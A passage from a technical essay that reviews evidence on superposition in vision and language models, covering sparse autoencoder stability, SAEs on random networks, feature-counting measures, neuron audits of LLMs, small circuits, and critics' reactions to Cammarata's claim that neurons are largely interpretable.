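| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 |
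| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 |
| SAE with the relaxed hull constraint | 89% | 0.927 |

The two SAEs that reconstructed DINOv2 best were also the least stable. Fel and colleagues suggest that roughly half of a TopK dictionary's concepts reappear when the seed changes. For example, the second most important latent for rabbits in one run had no good match in another, where the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. But an average similarity of 0.54 could also mean that nearly every latent changes somewhat, which would be less serious if the latents still responded to the same images.

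This instability is a problem for anyone who counts latents as features. If two runs each find 2,000 latents and many of them differ, either the model has far more than 2,000 features or the SAE can divide the same activations in many ways. A larger dictionary could help distinguish these explanations, because if the latents from both runs were real features, an SAE with room for all of them should find them together.

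The hull constraint nearly removes the instability while explaining almost as much variance, but part of this gain in stability may come from how the latents are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts at a particular cluster average. If the runs shared their cluster averages and started this way, they began with identical dictionaries, and the seed could affect only the rest of the training. A stricter test would recompute the clusters for each run from different images and start the latents at random points.

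Stability also doesn't show that the latents are correct. PCA gives the same directions every time, and convex NMF is slightly more stable than the constrained SAE even though it leaves nearly half the variance unexplained.

Fel and colleagues tested the dictionaries by finding, for each class, the latent closest to the direction that the model's own classifier uses. With 32,000 latents, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.29 with a TopK SAE to 0.50 with the best constrained version for a ViT, and from 0.31 to 0.62 for a ResNet-50. This is useful evidence because the classifier's directions come from the model, not the SAE.

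Another test used collages of four objects to check whether each kind of object got its own latent. On DINOv2, the constrained SAE scored 94 percent and the TopK SAE 81 percent. Because each kind of object is absent from most collages, a latent that never fires would also score fairly well, reaching 80 percent with 20 kinds of object. The test also gives no evidence about superposition, because each dictionary had only 9 to 20 latents, far fewer than the model has dimensions.

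### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

An SAE can also find interpretable latents that depend little on the model's training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the scale of the trained weights, and others had the models' initial weights.

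A language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it. The latent's score measured how well a model could use that description to judge whether highlighted words had really activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions had similar scores and often similar reconstruction quality. For the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Scores fell to about chance only in a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared.

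Latents in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the trained model became less tied to particular words in later layers. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well without representing anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The text may already have a sparse structure with more features than dimensions, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. Alternatively, a random network may create or strengthen such a structure. Either way, an SAE could correctly find sparse directions in a random network, but those directions would not show that training had packed useful features together.

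A comparable test on a vision transformer would train SAEs on the same architecture with random weights. I expect the comparison to matter most in early layers. A 16×16-pixel patch has 768 color values, and ViT-Base maps these to 768 dimensions, so even a random projection keeps almost all the information in the patch. Sparse coding of ordinary images produces detectors like those in the early visual cortex, so an SAE trained on a random vision transformer could well find edges and corners. A latent that responded to graffiti in many styles and colors would be much more surprising.

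The closest existing test on a vision model randomizes the SAE but not the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs from the *Prisma* collection with random SAEs of the same design on four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the two kinds were not always sharply different.

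The same paper's main experiments, on language models, included SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. The best of these explained about 7 to 8 percent less variance than fully trained SAEs and came within about 2 percent of them in a test of editing the model's behavior. A dictionary can therefore do well on common tests even if training has had little effect on its directions.

These results don't undermine every finding from vision SAEs. When Kim and colleagues removed the graffiti latent, for example, the model's classifications improved in the way you would expect from its label. Removing a random direction would be unlikely to do that for seven classes. But the results do make it risky to count every latent with a good description as a learned feature.

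### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how many features a layer represents without relying on the size of the dictionary. They train an SAE and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the total activation give F = 4. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dead latents add nothing to F, and rare ones add little. The measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of units, and the researchers interpret any value above 1 as superposition.

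Bereska and colleagues tested this on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Their estimated feature counts had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. In another test, on small networks that solved logic problems, the estimated count leveled off as the sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary grew, if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising because the SAE kept splitting features into smaller pieces. They therefore recommend comparing counts between networks with the same SAE settings, and not relying on the absolute numbers.

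Bereska and colleagues' results for image networks are comparisons of this kind. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly in ways that cause a network to make mistakes. If so, training a network to resist these changes should reduce its superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks that classified digits or clothing, and on ResNet-18, a larger network that classified small color photographs.

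Adversarial training increased the effective number of features when the network had only two classes to distinguish, in some cases doubling it, but reduced the number by up to 60 percent when there were ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost features and later ones gained them.

The dependence on width fits the idea that networks have limited room for features. But the feature counts are relative to the same network without adversarial training, so they don't show whether any layer had more features than channels. The SAEs also couldn't have found very large numbers of features, because each had only four latents per channel.

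Even an absolute count would not show whether a network uses superposition, because F measures how evenly the network uses the latents, not whether it can distinguish them. Suppose two channels represent the angle and strength of a curve, and an SAE divides the angle into eight equally active latents. Then F is 8 and ψ is 4, although the channels represent only two quantities.

The measure can also miss superposition. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. If its layer had 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, which they would interpret as no superposition. Yet the layer would represent 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, which is superposition by the usual definition. This is possible because most of the features are rarely active.

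### Similarity between networks

Superposition should also make two networks' activations less similar than their features. Networks trained on the same images may learn the same features but represent them with different overlapping directions.

Liu and colleagues calculated how large this effect could be. If a layer with m dimensions represents n features with values z, its activations are y = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions. They showed that several standard similarity measures depend on the overlaps between these directions, AᵀA, as well as on the features. If two networks represent the same n features in unrelated random directions, and n is much larger than m, two of these measures give a similarity of about m/n, or about 0.1 for 7,680 features in 768 dimensions. Two networks with identical features can look less similar than two that share only some features,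 if the first pair compresses its features more.

If superposition has this effect in real networks, separating the features with SAEs should make the networks look more similar. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) tested this on pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The study matched each unit in one network with the most similar units in the other, then did the same with SAE latents. In the vision transformers, latents matched better than units at both depths tested. In ResNet-50, they matched better in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one.

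This pattern fits the expectation that superposition increases with depth. But a rotated basis would also make units match badly, and an SAE could undo the rotation and improve the match even if there were no superposition. The vision transformer "units" were outputs of MLP blocks, which have the same coordinates as the residual stream, so poor matches between them are even less surprising.

Linear regression is a better test because it can undo a rotation. If neither network had superposition and both had the same features, regression could predict one network's activations perfectly from the other's. Longon and colleagues found that regression generally predicted a network's units better from the other network's SAE latents than from the other network's units. The latents also improved predictions of activity in the human visual cortex, by 13.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 percent for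 the vision transformer. But predicting latents from latents worked less well than predicting units from units, perhaps because both SAEs introduced errors.

They included random SAEs as a control, since a larger set of sparse variables might help regression whatever those variables represent. They still could not rule out that the trained SAEs were creating useful new variables instead of recovering the network's features. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so its latents can help predict things that no linear combination of the original units could.

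When Liu and colleagues tested DINO and CLIP, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did in most comparisons. But they trained the SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's latents. The latents also had twice as many dimensions as the activations. We would therefore expect better predictions from this training with or without superposition.

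A fairer test would train each SAE on a single model, compare it with a nonlinear network of the same size that has no sparsity penalty, and repeat this for models of several widths. If superposition is responsible, separating the features should help less as models get wider, because fewer features have to share each dimension.

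## How vision models compare with language models

Most recent work on superposition studies language models. Its results can be compared with those for image models only if both describe the same kind of space, use the same measure, and come from models of similar size. The best-known results rarely meet all three conditions.

The choice of space can greatly affect a comparison between vision and language models. A language model has the same two spaces as a vision transformer, hidden neurons and a residual stream, although its tokens are words or parts of words instead of patches. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for one behavior, in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They described the same MLP blocks both by their hidden neurons and by the coordinates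 of the vectors that the blocks add to the residual stream. Circuits made of output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of hidden neurons. Comparing stream coordinates in a vision transformer with hidden neurons in a language model could therefore show a large difference that has nothing to do with images or text.

Researchers also mean different things by "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion but not another.

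The most quoted figure of 2026 comes from the language model Qwen3-32B. This model has 32 billion parameters, about 360 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, the largest image model in the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues.

### Single neurons, then and now

Early studies of language models had little success interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata cites two from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started automated the explanation of neurons and found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

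The table puts these next to later results and the closest equivalents for image models.

| Input | Model | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | InceptionV1, last layer | Units that are easy to interpret | Almost none | Cammarata |
| Text | One-layer model, 2023 | Median score from 0 to 14 | 0 | Cammarata |
| Text | OpenAI project, 2023 | Interpretable neurons | 1.7% | Cammarata |
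| Images | Modernized InceptionV1, last layer, 2026 | Units that are easy to interpret | 99–100% | Cammarata |
| Text | Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% | Cammarata |
| Images | Nine models, 2023 | People choosing which of two photographs activates a unit more | About 80% | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Text | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 | Software predicting whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% | Tigges and colleagues |

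The share of interpretable units rose from almost none to almost all in both image and language models. The table therefore gives little reason to think that one kind of model mixes its features more than the other. It also doesn't show how much of the rise came from better tools and how much from newer models, because researchers used the two together. For images, Cammarata partly separated these causes by retraining the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produced messy late layers. A similar check for language would apply the 2026 tools to the 2023 models.

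The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 7 percent of poles had two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97 percent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than having one main job.

One neuron for the *Titanic* shows how much the count of a neuron's "jobs" depends on the method. It also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages and steam engines, so including weaker activations raises its count. Cammarata's tool also reported some unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

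The audit counts poles instead of neurons, which makes it harder to compare with results for image models. In Qwen3-32B, a hidden neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron could detect ships at its positive pole and French verbs at its negative pole, and the audit would count two clean poles even though the neuron responds to two unrelated things. In contrast, an InceptionV1 channel has no negative values after its ReLU, and the GELU in a standard vision transformer never goes below about −0.17.

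Representing two unrelated features as opposite directions along one dimension is a basic form of superposition, which the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned readily. Even if every pole of a neuron, positive or negative, represented exactly one feature, a layer could still represent up to twice as many features as it has neurons. Ruling out this form of superposition would require checking whether the two poles of each neuron represent related features.

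### Testing descriptions and outputs

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its strong activations into "modes" by the circuits involved. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

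Research agents (language models that run their own experiments) then wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used the description to predict the neuron's behavior. The 95 percent in the table is the score for distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description would often be enough to recognize a passage about Colorado.

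A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted word by word from the description. This undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard if the descriptions had missed what the neurons respond to.

The harder test would also work well on vision transformers. One could describe a hidden neuron from the images that activate it, use the description to predict its activation on every patch of a new image, replace the real activations with the predictions, and measure how much of the model's accuracy this recovers.

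All of these results depend on the inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreak prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these. Image studies have the same weakness when they take both their examples and their tests from ImageNet.

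What a neuron adds to the residual stream may be more informative than what activates it. A neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. If it responded to both cats and cars, that vector would have to add both concepts whenever the neuron fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

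This is better evidence against arbitrary packing than a coherent set of top examples, because it concerns what the rest of the model receives. It doesn't settle the problem of the two poles, since a negative activation adds the same vector with its sign reversed, and positive and negative activations never happen at the same time. The J-lens could also miss a concept that is weak or hard to put into words.

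One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output serves a single function.

Shared words should make units appear to mix concepts more often in language models than in image classifiers. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird called a crane and the machine, so a classifier has to give them different outputs, whereas a language model has to produce the same word for both. CLIP, which learns from captions, may fall somewhere in between, as its unit for Spider-Man and spiders suggests. No experiment covered here compares the three directly.

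### How many neurons each token needs

If only a few neurons matter at a time, researchers can hope to study them individually. Tigges and colleagues measured how many matter by keeping the most strongly activated neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

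This left out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai, an account on the forum LessWrong, included it, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

The same study tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing each a 2.9 percent rise in loss. Among dense models, which have no router, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

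| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers measure how much a person would have to read. A model could need 286,000 neurons on a token whether each neuron has one clear job or every feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, so the count neither supports nor refutes superposition.

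Comparing models of different sizes can mislead. A vision transformer with 36,864 hidden neurons can't need 286,000 of them, and comparing the share of neurons each model needs would favor the larger model. A better comparison would use a vision transformer and a language model with about the same number of hidden neurons and allow the same relative loss of performance in both.

The router in mixture-of-experts models further complicates the comparison. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the grouping. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, but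 dense models are the safer comparison with InceptionV1 and ViT-Base, which have no router.

### Small circuits

For their circuits, Arora and colleagues used a test of subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence has a counterpart in which the subject changes from plural to singular, or the other way round. To estimate how much a neuron v matters, they calculated

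attribution = Δv · ∂m/∂v

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and Δv is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. They took the derivative through a simplified version of the model, with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones, which gave better results than an older method. They then kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set all the others to their average activations in the original model. A circuit's faithfulness is

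(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone preserves the whole preference. They also did the reverse, removing only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The same neuron at two different words counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring latents.

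In vision transformers, Kim and colleagues found that circuits of latents preserved much more of a class score than circuits of neurons. Their neurons appear to have been coordinates of the residual stream, the same choice that made the language circuits 100 times larger, so the result may not reflect a difference between images and text. Repeating the experiment with hidden neurons might close much of the gap.

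*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* is a more serious contrast because it also concerns units. In AlexNet, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and clear than those based on principal components, the directions that PCA finds. This fits the older evidence that AlexNet spreads its features over many channels.

PCA can't show that AlexNet has more features than channels, because it can't return more directions than there are channels. The vision and language tasks also differ. Subject-verb agreement is a single distinction between two verbs, and a language model can have a small circuit for it while spreading most other things widely. A closer match in an image model would be a circuit for one visual distinction, such as left-facing versus right-facing dogs.

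### Comparing dictionaries

Dictionaries for image models can be much larger than those for language models relative to the width of the residual stream, yet fairly close in total size. The *Prisma* SAEs for CLIP have 64 latents for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or 49,152 in total. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama have 8 latents for each of 4,096 dimensions, or 32,768 in total.

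L0 and variance explained are also hard to compare between vision and language models. An L0 of 64 is about 8 percent of CLIP's dimensions but less than 2 percent of Llama's. Variance explained can look high if a few coordinates vary far more than the others. If 10 of 1,000 coordinates each have 100 times the variance of each of the others, an SAE that reconstructs only those 10 explains about half the variance. Such extreme coordinates occur in the residual streams of some language models, so a given percentage may mean less there than in an image model without them.

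The share of loss recovered is closer to what matters, but it can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, replacing a layer with zeros raises it to 12, and replacing the layer with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.5. The SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that even a small increase in loss is a large setback for a model that is already good, because reducing the loss further takes so much computation.

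In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into a language model's residual stream usually made the model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate relied on extrapolating how loss falls with computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the point in a reply but noted that it is hard to find the right loss curve for a given model.

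No such conversion is available for the vision SAEs discussed earlier. The DINO SAEs recovered nearly all of the loss, but with more than 500 latents active at once, so they are hardly evidence that images are easier to describe sparsely. The natural next step would be to find out how much smaller an image model could be and still match the accuracy that remains after reconstruction.

A vision-language model would allow a much fairer comparison. In many of these models, image and text tokens pass through the same residual stream and hidden neurons. Researchers could train one SAE on equal numbers of both and compare L0 and reconstruction error for each kind. They could also check whether neurons that respond to a single concept in text also respond to a single concept in images. Because the model's size, width and architecture would be the same for both, any difference would have to come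 from the inputs or from how the model learned to handle them.

### Why images and text might differ

Rarity is the reason that follows most directly from the toy models. An ImageNet class appears in about one training image in a thousand, while many names and technical terms appear less than once in a million words. Two unrelated features that each appear once in a thousand inputs coincide about once in a million inputs, while two that each appear once in a million coincide about once in a trillion, so they can share dimensions with almost no interference. Language models should therefore use more superposition for their rarest features, unless those features affect the loss too little for the model to learn them.

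Researchers have demonstrated the effect of rarity on superposition only in toy networks, and applying it to the comparison between vision and language models is conjecture. Any difference in rarity may also depend more on the training data than on images as such. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which contain far more rare things than ImageNet does.

An SAE can split a single continuous variable, such as an angle, among many latents, which could make image models appear to have more features than they do. This may have happened with the curves in InceptionV1. But language models also have curved structures, such as the circle for the days of the week. Continuous variables plausibly take up a larger share of the representations in image models than in language models, but this is not established.

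Neighboring image patches often show the same sky or fur, whereas neighboring words usually differ. An image model can therefore spread information over positions as well as dimensions, much as InceptionV1 could recover the angle of a curve from the trail of active positions. That would reduce the need for superposition at any one position. But a patch may contain several objects, textures and colors at once, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may contain more information than text. Both would increase the need for superposition. The results so far don't show which effect is larger.

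Shared content also affects the SAE itself, since 196 patches from one photograph are far from independent examples. One check would be to train one SAE on every patch from a set of images and another on the same number of patches, each from a different image. If the second SAE learned noticeably different latents, some of the apparent difference between images and text would come from the sampling.

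The last proposed cause is architecture. Every modern language model discussed here has a residual stream, but InceptionV1 does not. This could explain a difference between InceptionV1 and Qwen, but not one between a vision transformer and a language model, which have nearly the same architecture. Whether a model has a residual stream may well be the most important distinction, because superposition could be common in residual streams and rare in hidden neurons.

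### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors argues for exactly that division. The claim applies to well-trained transformers that are at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. There are four reasons behind it:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden neurons do.
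- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it was worth.
- VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons.

Across all blocks, ViT-Base has 36,864 hidden neurons writing into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons writing into 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension. Within a single block, the hidden layer is about four times as wide as the stream in both models. If the total number of neurons per dimension is a reasonable guide to how much compression a stream needs, language models need more than vision transformers. However, many neurons may write the same feature, and later layers may not use much of what earlier ones wrote.

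Interference limits how much a model can use superposition. A hidden neuron reads a feature from the residual stream with a small error, which its nonlinearity can remove if the error is small enough. If the hidden neurons also packed features together, the next readout would add a second error to whatever remained of the first. Keeping features separate in the neurons lets the model remove noise regularly. This may explain why Linsefors expects compression in either the residual stream or the hidden neurons, but not both. Linsefors bases the noise argument partly on toy models of computation in superposition, so it does not yet show what happens in real transformers.

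The VPD count comes from a trained model, but like an SAE's feature count, it depends on what the method treats as one component. VPD could merge several small mechanisms into one. The count would be more convincing if it stayed below the number of neurons under a range of settings.

Researchers at Anthropic agree about the stream but not about the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer through its "virtual weights". These measure how strongly one feature affects another through the stream. In the simplest case, if one feature writes the vector dᵢ and another reads along rⱼ, the virtual weight is

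Vᵢⱼ = rⱼ · dᵢ

Because the stream has few dimensions, this product is often nonzero even for unrelated features. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model. Two components that never appear together in real text can have a large weight between them, and someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the connection is useful to the model.

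They also describe neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on context. Their note is from August 2026, before Cammarata's essay and the November studies of neurons. The later results make that description less certain, but they do not resolve the problem of interference weights, because even if each neuron represented only one feature, its output would still have to pass through a residual stream crowded with other features.

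One objection to Linsefors is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest how this could happen without any neuron having unrelated functions. A neuron that adds "John" could help with many facts about people and programs called John, and each fact could use a different combination of such neurons. Whether each fact then counts as a feature in superposition depends on whether later layers read the combination as a unit, the same question that arose earlier with the jeeps and delivery vans.

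For image models, the argument predicts that vision transformers have hidden neurons that each represent one feature and a compressed residual stream. It makes no clear prediction for InceptionV1, whose channels must both compute with information and store it for later layers. The argument may not apply to ImageNet classifiers at all, because a large network that learns only 1,000 classes may have spare capacity. If so, finding no superposition in one would be weak evidence about models without spare capacity.

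### Reactions to Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay started from an image model, but the public argument was mostly about language models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three critical replies:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and thought that it didn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 percent, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
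- Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture of interpretability.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Potts's description was fair in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits. The November studies tested parts of the hunch and supported them reasonably well. Hilton's percentage looks like a rough judgement, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand. But the objection behind it holds even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, because people could know what each of the 286,000 neurons needed for one token does and still be far from understanding how they produce the next word together.

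In the digest, none of the three disputes the new reading of unit 4e:55. Their objections are about how much it implies for models thousands of times larger than InceptionV1.

Cammarata acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that the good news has limits and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. That question is central to superposition. An audit of single neurons can show that most are clean, meaning they don't have unrelated functions, but it would miss a feature that exists only as a pattern across many clean neurons.
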